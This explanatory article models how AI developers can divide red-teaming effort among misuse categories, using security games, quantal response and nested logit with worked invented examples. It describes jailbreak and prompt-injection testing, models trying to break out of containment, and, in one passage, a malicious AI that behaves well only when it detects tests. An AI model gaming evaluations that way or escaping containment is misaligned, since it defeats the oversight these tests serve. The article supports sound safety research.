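# Allocating AI red-teaming effort with models of boundedly rational attackers and uncertain payoffs

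## What is the problem of dividing a red-teaming budget among threats?

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it cause or assist harm, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before other people exploit them. A tester might persuade a chatbot to run a phone scam, or hide instructions in an email for an AI assistant to read and obey. OpenAI began using outside red-teamers with the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dedicated team at Microsoft had tested more than 100 products by October 2024.

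People can misuse a general-purpose model in far more ways than any team can test. Developers therefore sort misuse into threat categories, such as fraud or computer intrusion, and divide their red-teaming budget among them. Misusers choose among the same categories, and their choice depends partly on which ones the developer has made difficult. Researchers have studied a similar problem for years in airports, ports and wildlife reserves, where a few guards must protect many targets. Some of their models allow for attackers who choose well but imperfectly, most often through a rule called quantal response.

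### Scarce testing and how developers ration it

Good testing takes skilled people a long time, and it takes longer as defences improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two tests of leading systems released six months apart. In each, the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. The first test took 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. These times cover finding one jailbreak in one category of misuse, and don't include fixing the weakness.

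Automation helps red teams run more tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found fully manual testing impractical at Microsoft's scale and built software to generate attacks and score the responses, though they still relied on specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further, describing teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to break out of its research systems. This tests containment rather than misuse by customers, but it suggests that the number of attack attempts may soon no longer be the main limit on red-teaming. Staff would still need time to decide which findings matter and fix them.

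Red-teamers therefore have to choose which threats to test first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the choice with a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone talking an employee into opening the vault. If it prepares for the wrong intruder, it can have a false sense of security.

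AI developers make this choice mostly by expert judgement. According to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams at OpenAI usually set the first priorities, based on where they expect a new model to be more capable, which content policies have caused trouble before and how people will probably use the product. Outside experts then expand or refine the list. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Microsoft's team starts from the damage an attack could do and works backwards to how an adversary might cause it. It also skips attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot read an encoded message will not obey harmful instructions hidden in one.

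Policy lists and severity rankings also help determine which threats get tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Within the weapons category, OpenAI puts biological evaluations first because the potential severity is higher. The company's separate Preparedness Framework has used a stricter filter. A capability counted as risk-relevant only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion fell outside that framework, and OpenAI's *Updating our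 Preparedness Framework* assigned it to usage rules and misuse investigations. These lists also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

A manager who knows that biology ranks first still doesn't know whether intrusion should get half as many weeks or a tenth as many. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closer to giving amounts. It provides step-by-step estimates of cyberattacks with and without AI help, including how many people attack and how often they try. These estimates are meant to help direct scarce mitigation and assessment effort. But even good estimates of today's attacks must be combined with an account of what attackers will do after the developer has spent the budget.

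The UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to jailbreak models for malicious requests outside biology, and it attributes differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences. Effort doesn't fully explain the gap between categories, since a category with few legitimate uses is also easier to block. But a misuser today will find much weaker defences in some categories than in others, partly because of how developers have divided their attention.

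### An attacker who chooses

Suppose a developer has eight weeks of testing to divide among three categories: fraud, computer intrusion and a severe weapons-related category. Before any testing, an attempt in each category has a 0.5 chance of success. The attacker spends resources on an attempt whether or not it works, and can instead do nothing, for a payoff of 0. The figures are invented, and the attacker's gains and the public's harm are in different units.

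| Category | Attacker's gain if successful | Attacker's cost per attempt | Attacker's expected payoff | Harm if successful | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Computer intrusion | 12 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Weapons | 20 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No attempt | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected payoff is the average result of an attempt if the attacker could repeat it many times. For category $i$, with chance of success $p_i$, gain $G_i$ and cost $C_i$, it is

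$$U_i = p_i G_i - C_i.$$

The attacker's payoff from fraud is therefore $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the same formula for a cyberattack, but simplifies by assuming that the attacker's gain equals the victim's loss. The example here treats gain and harm separately because a weapons attack can do far more harm than its perpetrator gains.

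Suppose first that misuse, like a hardware fault, occurs at a fixed frequency, with a third of attempts in each category whatever the developer does. The average harm per attempt is then about 35.2. If testers find and fix enough weaknesses to reduce the success rate for fraud from 0.5 to 0.3, the average falls by only about 0.07. With fixed frequencies, however, making one category safer can never increase the total expected harm, so the developer can spend each week of testing where it reduces that harm most.

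Now suppose a single attacker chooses among the categories. A perfectly rational attacker picks the one with the highest expected payoff, which game theorists call the best response. At first that is fraud, and the expected harm is 0.5. After the same improvement, the expected payoff from fraud falls to $0.3 \times 10 - 1 = 2$, while the payoff from intrusion is still 3. The attacker switches to intrusion, and expected harm rises tenfold to 5, even though the testers have made fraud harder. This movement of attackers from a hardened category to a softer one is called displacement.

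Attackers can also give up. Fraud is not worth attempting once its chance of success falls below 0.1, and intrusion is not worth attempting below 0.25. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly describe the goal of practical cybersecurity as increasing the resources a successful attack requires, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the same idea in a risk estimate based on how long a novice would be willing to spend on an attempt and how the chance of success grows with that time. Whether testing shifts attackers to other threats or discourages them altogether depends on their other options.

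Assuming fixed frequencies causes problems elsewhere in AI testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI system that may itself be malicious. If a malicious system misbehaved on 1% of tasks regardless of circumstances, about a thousand clean tests would reduce the probability of malice from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the system can tell tests from real use and behaves well only in tests, the same results are very weak evidence that it isn't malicious. Treating a human misuser's behaviour as constant is the same statistical mistake, because that behaviour also responds to testing.

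### Moving first

Game theory has a standard model for a defender who must act before a watchful attacker. In a Stackelberg security game the defender commits to a way of dividing limited resources among targets. The attacker observes that commitment and then chooses one target. Each target $t$ comes with four numbers. The defender's utility is $U_d^c(t)$ if the attacked target is covered and $U_d^u(t)$ if it is uncovered, and the attacker's utilities are $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$. Coverage never hurts the defender or helps the attacker, so

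$$U_d^c(t) \ge U_d^u(t) \quad \text{and} \quad U_a^u(t) \ge U_a^c(t).$$

The defender can choose among schedules at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible schedule, and it can work better than any fixed schedule. Suppose one guard protects two gates, and an intruder gains 2 by getting through gate A, 1 by getting through gate B, and 0 by meeting the guard. If the guard always stands at A, the intruder can go through B and gain 1. If the guard instead picks a gate at random each day, choosing A with probability 2/3, the intruder can expect to gain only 2/3 at either gate. The intruder could learn these odds by watching for months, but that wouldn't help, because the guard's location on any given day would still be unknown.

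In general, if the defender covers target $t$ with probability $c_t$, the attacker's expected payoff there is

$$c_t\,U_a^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t).$$

The defender chooses the probabilities that give it the best result when the attacker makes a best response to them. If two targets are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is to assume it attacks the one that is better for the defender. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a study of deception in computer networks, defines a strong Stackelberg equilibrium this way.

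A developer commits to its allocation in a fairly literal sense, because most of the testing happens before release and the fixes ship with the model. Unlike a guard's protection, a fix lasts after the tester leaves, which changes the mathematics. Misusers do not see the testing schedule, but they can see some of the results. Successful jailbreaks circulate on online forums, and OpenAI publishes details of its red-teaming in the documents that accompany major models.

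In this model, an untested weapons attempt has an expected payoff of 0, no better than doing nothing, so by the tie-breaking convention a perfectly rational attacker never makes one. A developer who trusted the model completely would therefore never spend a week on weapons, despite their harm of 200, while one who ranked threats by severity would start there and might spend all eight weeks on them.

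The first plan is fragile. If the attacker values a successful weapons attempt at 30 instead of 20, the expected payoff of an attempt rises to 5, more than that of fraud, and the expected harm rises from 0.5 to 100. An attacker who misjudges the odds could choose weapons even with the original payoffs. The second plan leaves fraud and intrusion as they were, though most of the attackers in the example may prefer them. A sensible division depends on how reliably attackers pick their best option and how well the developer knows what each option is worth to them.

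### The proposal to assign evaluators by a security game

US air marshals, the Coast Guard and the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used security games to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) cites savings of more than $100 million for the US government and proposes using the method for AI oversight. Milind Tambe, one of its four authors, also worked on the airport and Coast Guard systems, so the team knows the method well and has some stake in its adoption.

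The part of the proposal that bears on red-teaming is called evaluator allocation. The targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law. The resources are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents, each with different strengths and costs. Payoffs differ by area. For example, coding errors may be frequent but do little harm, while medical errors may be rarer but much more harmful. The auditing organisation solves the game to decide how much reviewer effort goes to each area, with some randomness so that nobody can rely on an area going unchecked. The reviewers then red-team the model in their assigned areas using any methods they choose. An organisation could repeat the exercise after release as the model and its users change.

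Kim and colleagues identify several obstacles. The payoffs have to reflect rare disasters rather than average error, and there is no agreed way to set them. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework treats them all as resources in one game. Many AI tasks have several linked steps, so it's unclear what should count as a single target. Models and adversaries change over time. A developer would also have to learn how attackers behave from limited material, such as jailbreak logs and records of earlier red-teaming.

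Anyone solving such a game for a real model will also have to decide what the adversary represents. In the proposal, it can be either an attacker who exploits lightly monitored areas or uncertainty about where failures will occur, and the two call for different allocations. If the adversary is a worst case that always falls where the harm is greatest, the only threat worth considering in the invented example is weapons, with an expected harm of 100. If it is a person pursuing the payoffs in the table, the first move is fraud, with an expected harm of 0.5.

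The assumption that attackers see the defender's strategy also needs care. In discussing audits of training data, Kim and colleagues concede that full visibility is unrealistic but defend the assumption as conservative, because a policy that works despite partial leaks should also work under milder conditions. That argument is reasonable for visibility but does not extend to perfect rationality, since assuming perfect rationality leaves the weapons category untested in the example. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest studying weaker and more realistic attackers.

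The paper contains no experiment, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a test of quantal response for dividing AI red-teaming effort. The closest tested work covers only parts of the problem. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) divides a limited number of attempts among a fixed library of attack methods, using past success rates, the wording of each request and feedback during testing. This allocates effort among techniques, but a developer with eight weeks must allocate it among threats.

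*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the budgeting question. It lets the evaluator decide how many trials to give each test scenario. With 6% of the full trial budget, it recovered 86% of what a perfectly informed evaluator could have found, 3.5 times as much as an even split of the same trials. This is strong evidence that a well-chosen division of test effort finds more serious failures than an even one, but it doesn't show where attackers would go once the developer had fixed those failures. *Beyond Best Response* does model an attacker who chooses noisily, but its defender uses deception to protect a computer network and does not test an AI model.

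## How do models of noisy choice predict what an attacker will attempt?

In the invented example, a perfectly rational attacker always commits fraud, because it is worth 4, while intrusion is worth 3 and weapons and no attempt are each worth 0. Under quantal response, the attacker chooses each option with some probability, which is lower the less the option is worth. "Quantal" means only that people choose among separate options, such as brands of car, instead of choosing an amount.

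Most security-game research uses the logit form of quantal response. If $U_i$ is the expected payoff of option $i$, the attacker chooses it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

The sum covers every option, including no attempt. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly choices follow payoffs.

At λ = 1, fraud gets a weight of $e^4 \approx 54.6$, intrusion gets $e^3 \approx 20.1$, and weapons and no attempt, both worth 0, get 1 each. Dividing each weight by the total of 76.7 gives probabilities of about 71% for fraud, 26% for intrusion, 1.3% for weapons and 1.3% for no attempt.

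The expected harm is then about 3.0 per attacker, compared with 0.5 if the attacker always chose fraud. Only one attacker in 77 makes a weapons attempt, but these attempts contribute 1.3 of the expected harm, as much as intrusion and more than three times as much as fraud. A developer who used this model would have a reason to test the weapons category, which they would not have if they assumed attackers were perfectly rational.

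### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the attacker picks the option $i$ with the highest $U_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error that the defender cannot see. According to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Thurstone used a normal distribution for the errors, which works well for two options but gives no convenient formula for three or more.

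The Gumbel distribution does. It has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side, and the probability that an error falls below $z$ is

$$\Pr(\varepsilon_i < z) = \exp(-e^{-\lambda z}).$$

Now suppose each option has its own independent error from this distribution. Option $i$ wins with a total of $u$ if its own total is $u$ and every other total is lower. Multiplying those probabilities together and adding up over all values of $u$ gives

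$$q_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lambda e^{-\lambda(u-U_i)} \exp\Big(-\sum_j e^{-\lambda(u-U_j)}\Big)\,du.$$

Write $S$ for $\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}$ and substitute $t = e^{-\lambda u}$. The integral becomes

$$q_i = e^{\lambda U_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{S},$$

which is the logit formula. McFadden reports that no other distribution of independent, identical errors produces it (the survey uses an older name, Weibull, for the same distribution).

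There is some reason to expect Gumbel errors in practice. Betancourt (2026) explains in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that the distribution can arise when each error is the largest of many random quantities. That might suit an attacker who judges a category by the best scheme they can think of in it. But much of the Gumbel distribution's appeal is convenience, since most related distributions lead to integrals with no known closed-form solution.

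*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought these models into game theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. Each player's choice probabilities therefore depend on everyone else's, and at equilibrium they are all consistent with one another. As the errors shrink, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

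Stackelberg security games usually include noise only in the attacker's response, not in both players' choices. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues argue in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013) that the defender can compute its best strategy with software, and that adding noise to that strategy could only hurt. The attacker's probabilities then follow directly from the payoffs, with no circular problem to solve. This one-sided version also suits a developer who fixes weaknesses before release. The full equilibrium would make more sense if the developer and misusers had to move at the same time.

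### What the noise can stand for

An attacker may make mistakes, such as overrating the chance that a jailbreak will work. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) suggest that such errors may reflect the cost of processing information. The error term can also cover things that matter to the player but are missing from the model, they add. For example, a misuser may already own the malware an intrusion requires, or may want revenge on a particular company.

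McFadden points out that a single person whose preferences vary at random from one choice to the next produces the same choice probabilities as a population of people with different but fixed preferences. The 1.3% for weapons could therefore mean that every attacker has a one-in-77 chance of choosing weapons by mistake, or that one attacker in 77 prefers weapons and would choose them every time. In the second case, all of the attackers are perfectly rational.

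Both readings predict the same choices in one round but different choices afterward. People who made a mistake may correct it as they gain experience or hear about others' failures, while people with a fixed preference will try again. The second group may also be more dangerous. Someone who attempts a weapons attack because they have training the developer doesn't know about probably has a higher chance of success than the 0.5 in the example, in which case the calculation above understates the harm.

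A model with random errors can also be too flexible. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent but may follow a different distribution for each option, a quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. The same is true if the errors share a distribution but may depend on one another. A good fit in a single game is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the modeller restricted the errors beforehand.

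The logit formula restricts the predicted shares. In the example, it gives weapons and no attempt equal shares at every λ because both are worth 0. It also makes the odds of intrusion against no attempt the cube of the odds of fraud against intrusion, because the payoff gaps are 3 and 1. If real attackers departed from either pattern, the developer would know that the payoffs or the model were wrong.

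### How λ changes the forecast

At λ = 0 payoffs don't matter and each of the four options gets 25%. As λ grows, the attacker becomes perfectly rational.

| λ | Fraud | Intrusion | Weapons | No attempt | Expected harm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 32% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 9.1 |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.1 |
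| 5 | 99% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.5 |

The forecast for weapons, the most harmful category, is also the most sensitive to λ. As λ rises from 0.5 to 2, the predicted share for fraud less than doubles, while the share for weapons falls by a factor of more than 200. A developer could therefore estimate λ well enough to predict fraud and still be badly wrong about weapons.

Noise makes things worse for the defender in this example because a random attacker often picks the weapons category, but it doesn't always have that effect. In the computer networks that *Beyond Best Response* models, a nearly random attacker is a weak opponent, and the defender's best achievable result is worst against a moderately random one, at a λ of about 0.5. The effect of noise depends on whether the options that a careful attacker would avoid are harmless or disastrous for everyone else.

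The appropriate value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Suppose one unit in the example stands for $1,000. In dollars, the gap between fraud and intrusion is 1,000 instead of 1, and an attacker with λ = 1 would almost never choose intrusion. To keep the original forecast, the modeller has to use a λ of 0.001 per dollar. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that a modeller can estimate only the product of λ and the payoffs from choices, however much data there is. The standard model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, has a λ of 0.76, but that figure is for a laboratory game with payoffs between −10 and 10. It does not transfer to a model of AI misuse with payoffs in dollars or on a different scale, such as 1 to 100.

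The parameter λ determines the size of the errors. Their variance is $\pi^2/(6\lambda^2)$, according to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, so at λ = 1 a typical error (one standard deviation) is about 1.3. That is larger than the gap between fraud and intrusion, so attackers often misrank those two, but it is less than a third of the gap between fraud and weapons.

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the predictions, because the formula depends only on differences between payoffs. The payoff of 4 for fraud means 4 more than the attacker would get by staying away, so the predictions depend on the value of that outside option. If someone who stays away can instead get 3.5 from using a rival's model, the share who make no attempt on the developer's system rises from 1.3% to about 30%, even though that system hasn't changed.

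### When attackers don't calculate expected payoffs

The calculations so far assume that the attacker multiplies the gain by the chance of success and subtracts the cost, even if some error then creeps in. Nguyen and colleagues tried a simpler account called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. In their game, each target $t$ has a probability $x_t$ that a guard covers it, a reward $R_t^a$ for an attacker who gets through and a penalty $P_t^a$ for one whom the guard catches. The attacker adds up the three numbers with a weight on each:

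$$\hat U_t = w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t^a + w_3 P_t^a, \qquad q_t = \frac{e^{\hat U_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\hat U_s}}.$$

The formula has no λ because the weights already set the scale. An attacker who ignores the guards has $w_1 = 0$, while one who cares mostly about them has a large negative $w_1$.

Adding the chance of success and the reward, as SUQR does, gives different predictions from multiplying them. Suppose testing lowers an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 in both fraud, where a success is worth 10, and weapons, where it is worth 20. The expected payoff falls by 2 for fraud and 4 for weapons, but the SUQR score falls by the same amount for both. SUQR may be closer to how people decide when they glance at a few features and go with an overall impression. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people's use of such simple rules may explain SUQR's accuracy in their experiments.

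The closest equivalent to $x_t$ in AI misuse is probably how difficult a category looks, since there is no guard schedule for attackers to observe. Misusers might judge difficulty from failed attempts or from posts about working jailbreaks. A developer would have to find out which features misusers notice.

SUQR is mathematically the same as conditional logit, as Abbasi, Short and colleagues, in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, observe. Economists have used that model since the 1970s, following McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. The usual way to estimate its weights is maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that would have made the observed choices most probable. If $N_t$ people attacked target $t$, the quantity to maximise is

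$$\log L(w_1,w_2,w_3) = \sum_t N_t \log q_t.$$

Nguyen and colleagues show that this function is concave, so hill climbing from any starting point won't get stuck on a lower peak.

The same method can estimate λ when the payoffs are known. Suppose that, out of 100 potential misusers in the example, 60 attempt fraud, 30 attempt intrusion, 5 attempt a weapons attack and 5 do nothing. Their choices have an average payoff of $0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 3 = 3.3$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the λ at which the model predicts the same average, about 0.63. With this λ, the model predicts 59% fraud, 31% intrusion and just under 5% for each of the other two options, close to the invented data.

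Estimating three weights requires more varied data. Nguyen and colleagues had 33 people play ten games with eight targets each, so they could see how choices changed with coverage, rewards and penalties. A developer with three threat categories and an outside option has only three independent shares of attackers' choices to fit. Three weights can usually match those exactly, so a good fit would not be evidence that the choice model is right. The developer would need data from several periods or several AI models, in which the categories differed in difficulty.

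### Losses, guesses and different kinds of attacker

Prospect theory describes choices under risk by changing how people value outcomes and how they treat probabilities. Its value function judges each outcome $C$ against a reference point, here 0:

$$V(C) = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & C \ge 0 \\ -\theta(-C)^{\beta} & C < 0. \end{cases}$$

Yang and colleagues give typical values of 0.88 for both α and β and 2.25 for θ, so a loss counts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain.

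This matters in the example because a failed weapons attempt loses 10 and a failed fraud only 1. With these typical parameter values, and the probabilities left at 0.5, fraud is worth about 2.3, intrusion 0.5 and a weapons attempt −4.7. Using these results in the logit formula at λ = 1 cuts the weapons share from 1.3% to less than 0.1%. The exact figure is only illustrative because the new values are on a different scale, so λ would need to be re-estimated. Still, a developer who ignored attackers' dislike of losses could greatly overestimate how many would attempt an attack that brings a large loss if it fails.

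The theory also replaces each probability with a weight. It usually assumes that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. If that holds for misusers, hardening a category deters them less than expected, because they treat a small remaining chance of success as larger than it is. Abbasi and colleagues found the opposite distortion in their experiments, so a developer can't assume which way misusers' estimates are skewed. Basic prospect theory has no noise, so the attacker always picks the option with the highest value. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also tested combinations of prospect theory and SUQR.

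In level-k reasoning, players act on guesses about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player assumes a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player assumes a level-1 opponent, and so on. Yang and colleagues left it out of their models because the attacker in a Stackelberg game sees the defender's strategy and doesn't need to guess it. But misusers of a newly released AI model may have to guess which categories the developer has hardened until jailbreaks and failures become public. A level-1 misuser would assume that protection is random and target the most valuable category, while a level-2 misuser would expect the developer to have protected that category.

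Attackers can also learn from their own results. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a model called SHARP, in which success makes similar targets more attractive in the next round and failure makes them less so. SHARP would suit misusers who return to whatever worked last time. It requires a record of successes and failures over several rounds, which a developer may have for banned accounts but not for people who were never caught.

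A mixture model divides attackers into types with different payoffs or different values of λ. If a share $\pi_k$ of attackers belongs to type $k$, the overall probability of option $i$ is

$$q_i = \sum_k \pi_k \frac{e^{\lambda_k U_i^k}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda_k U_j^k}}.$$

Suppose one attacker in 100 values a successful weapons attack at 30 instead of 20, which raises that attacker's expected payoff from an attempt from 0 to 5. At λ = 1, the overall share of weapons attempts rises from 1.3% to nearly 2%. The proportional increase is much greater if attackers rarely make mistakes. At λ = 5, ordinary attackers choose weapons about twice in a billion decisions, while the unusual 1% choose them almost every time, so the overall share is about 1%.

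For severe misuse, whether to model a single type of attacker or a mixture may be the most important choice in the model. If all attackers are of one type and choose carefully, the weapons category looks safe, but adding even a few committed attackers makes it look dangerous at any level of rationality. Security-game research has started to study such mixtures. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Pham, Mai and colleagues on games against varied attackers, each of whom follows quantal response.

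### How the drawing of categories changes the forecast

In the logit model, the forecast depends on how the developer divides attacks into categories. Suppose the team splits fraud into phone scams and fake invoices, each with the same expected payoff of 4 as before. Fraud now has two weights of 54.6 instead of one, and its total share rises from 71% to 83%. Intrusion falls from 26% to 15%, and weapons from 1.3% to less than 0.8%. Expected harm falls from about 3.0 to 1.9, although the developer has only changed the labels.

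Splitting the weapons category has the opposite effect. If a developer listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats separately and gave each an attacker payoff of 0, their combined share would rise from 1.3% to 5%, and expected harm would more than double. Two teams with the same beliefs about attackers could set quite different budgets because one used a longer list.

The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dividing one logit probability by another gives

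$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = e^{\lambda(U_i-U_j)},$$

so the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this in 1960, and McFadden illustrates the problem with a pony and two bicycles. If people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle, offering a second bicycle in another colour should leave the pony with half of them. The logit model gives the pony a third.

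This property is useful because a developer never sees the people who decided against an attempt. Under the logit model, their absence doesn't affect the odds among the remaining options, so λ can be estimated from recorded attempts alone. The forecast of 83% for fraud might also be right. Betancourt notes that a second bus on the same route will attract some drivers if it shortens the wait. Similarly, if phone scams and fake invoices are separate opportunities that attackers judge independently, two chances to find a good scheme will tempt more people than one. The forecast is wrong if attackers see the two as the same option.

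The property also leads to odd predictions about what attackers do when an option disappears. If fraud became impossible, the logit model would spread the former fraudsters across the other options in proportion to those options' existing shares, and the weapons share would rise from 1.3% to 4.5%. People who run phone scams seem unlikely to turn to weapons at the same rate as other attackers.

Nested logit lets some options resemble each other more than others. The modeller groups similar options into nests, and the attacker chooses a nest and then an option inside it. *Choices Are Not Independent* (Mai and Sinha, 2022) introduced the model to security games, with the example of a poacher who first picks a part of the forest and then a spot within it.

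In a common version, nest $n$ is worth

$$V_n = \frac{\sigma_n}{\lambda}\ln\sum_{j \in n} e^{\lambda U_j/\sigma_n},$$

and the attacker chooses among nests by the ordinary logit formula, with $V_n$ in place of the payoff. The number $\sigma_n$ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how distinct the options in the nest are. At 1 the model is ordinary quantal response. Close to 0, attackers treat the options as near-duplicates, and a nest is worth little more than its best member.

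For two identical options with payoff $U$, the value is $U + (\sigma_n/\lambda)\ln 2$. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* derives the same added term for a red and a blue bus. With the two kinds of fraud in one nest and λ = 1, fraud's predicted share is 83% at σ = 1, 78% at σ = 0.5 and 73% at σ = 0.1. As σ approaches 0, the share returns to 71%, its value before fraud was split into two kinds.

Mai and Sinha weight each nest by $W_n^{\sigma_n}$, where $W_n$ is the sum of $e^{\lambda U_j}$ over its options. They don't divide the payoffs by $\sigma_n$, so a small σ shrinks the value of the whole nest as well as the bonus for having two options. If only the fraud nest had σ = 0.5, its predicted share would fall to 32%, compared with 71% before fraud was split into two options. A developer who uses this formula should rescale the payoffs or estimate all the parameters together.

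Mai and Sinha found that a defender who ignored the nests suffered significant losses in simulations with σ drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. The simulated attackers were built to follow the nested model, so the result shows what a defender loses by ignoring nests if they exist. The paper has no data on whether real attackers group targets into nests. *Beyond Best Response* keeps the ordinary logit model because it is easier to compute, but acknowledges that it treats targets as independent.

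A developer would also have to learn which categories belong together. Betancourt explains that choices from a single, unchanging set of options cannot show this, so a year of misuse reports under constant defences would fit either model. The developer can learn more when one option becomes much harder and the others don't. If it blocks phone scams and the scammers mostly switch to fake invoices, the two belong in one nest. If they spread across the other categories in proportion to each one's existing share, the ordinary model is good enough. Before such data exist, the developer can merge categories that attackers would probably treat as interchangeable, and check whether the budget changes under other reasonable groupings.

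## How does testing change an attacker's prospects?

The choice models above take each category's chance of success as given, and the developer lowers that chance by testing. Testing makes an attack harder only if the testers find a weakness, engineers fix it, and the fix also stops variations of the same attack. A guard at a gate, by contrast, can stop an intruder just by being there.

### From weeks of testing to a chance of success

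Suppose each category contains many possible routes of attack, half of which work at the start. An attacker who tries one at random has a 0.5 chance of success. If testers find the same share of the remaining working routes each week, they make fewer discoveries as time goes on, because fewer working routes are left. In the invented example, four weeks of testing and fixing halve the chance of success. After $x_i$ weeks, the residual success probability in category $i$ is

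$$p_i(x_i) = 0.5 \times 2^{-x_i/4}.$$

The first week lowers the attacker's chance by 0.08, and the eighth by only 0.02. The attacker's expected payoff is now $p_i(x_i)G_i - C_i$.

| Weeks spent on the category | Chance of success | Payoff from fraud | Payoff from intrusion | Payoff from weapons |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.2 | −2.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
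| 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −7.5 |

Four weeks of testing lower an attacker's payoff by 2.5 for fraud but by 5 for weapons, because a lower chance of success reduces the payoff more when the prize is larger. Four weeks are also enough to make intrusion worth no more than not attacking. Fraud takes so few resources to attempt that even the full eight weeks would leave it slightly worthwhile.

This curve assumes that engineers close every weakness the testers find. Suppose instead that they fix 80% of them, and that three-quarters of the fixes hold against variations. Only 60% of discoveries then lead to lasting protection. If the testers never return to the others, the curve becomes

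$$p_i(x_i) = 0.5\,\big[1 - 0.6\,(1 - 2^{-x_i/4})\big].$$

Four weeks of testing now reduce the chance of success to 0.35 instead of 0.25, and no amount can bring it below 0.2. Fraud is still worth attempting at that level, so this developer would need better repairs to deter it.

Real systems do seem to have residual risk. Although safeguards have improved, every system the UK AI Security Institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

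### How quickly testers find weaknesses

Some evidence suggests that returns diminish. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated method refined its attacks step by step. Of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and by the third, each step was adding far fewer. But many successes may exploit the same weakness, so these figures don't show how many separate weaknesses a team would find in a month. The discovery rate in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is a better measure for a developer because it counts unique, validated weaknesses per unit of time.

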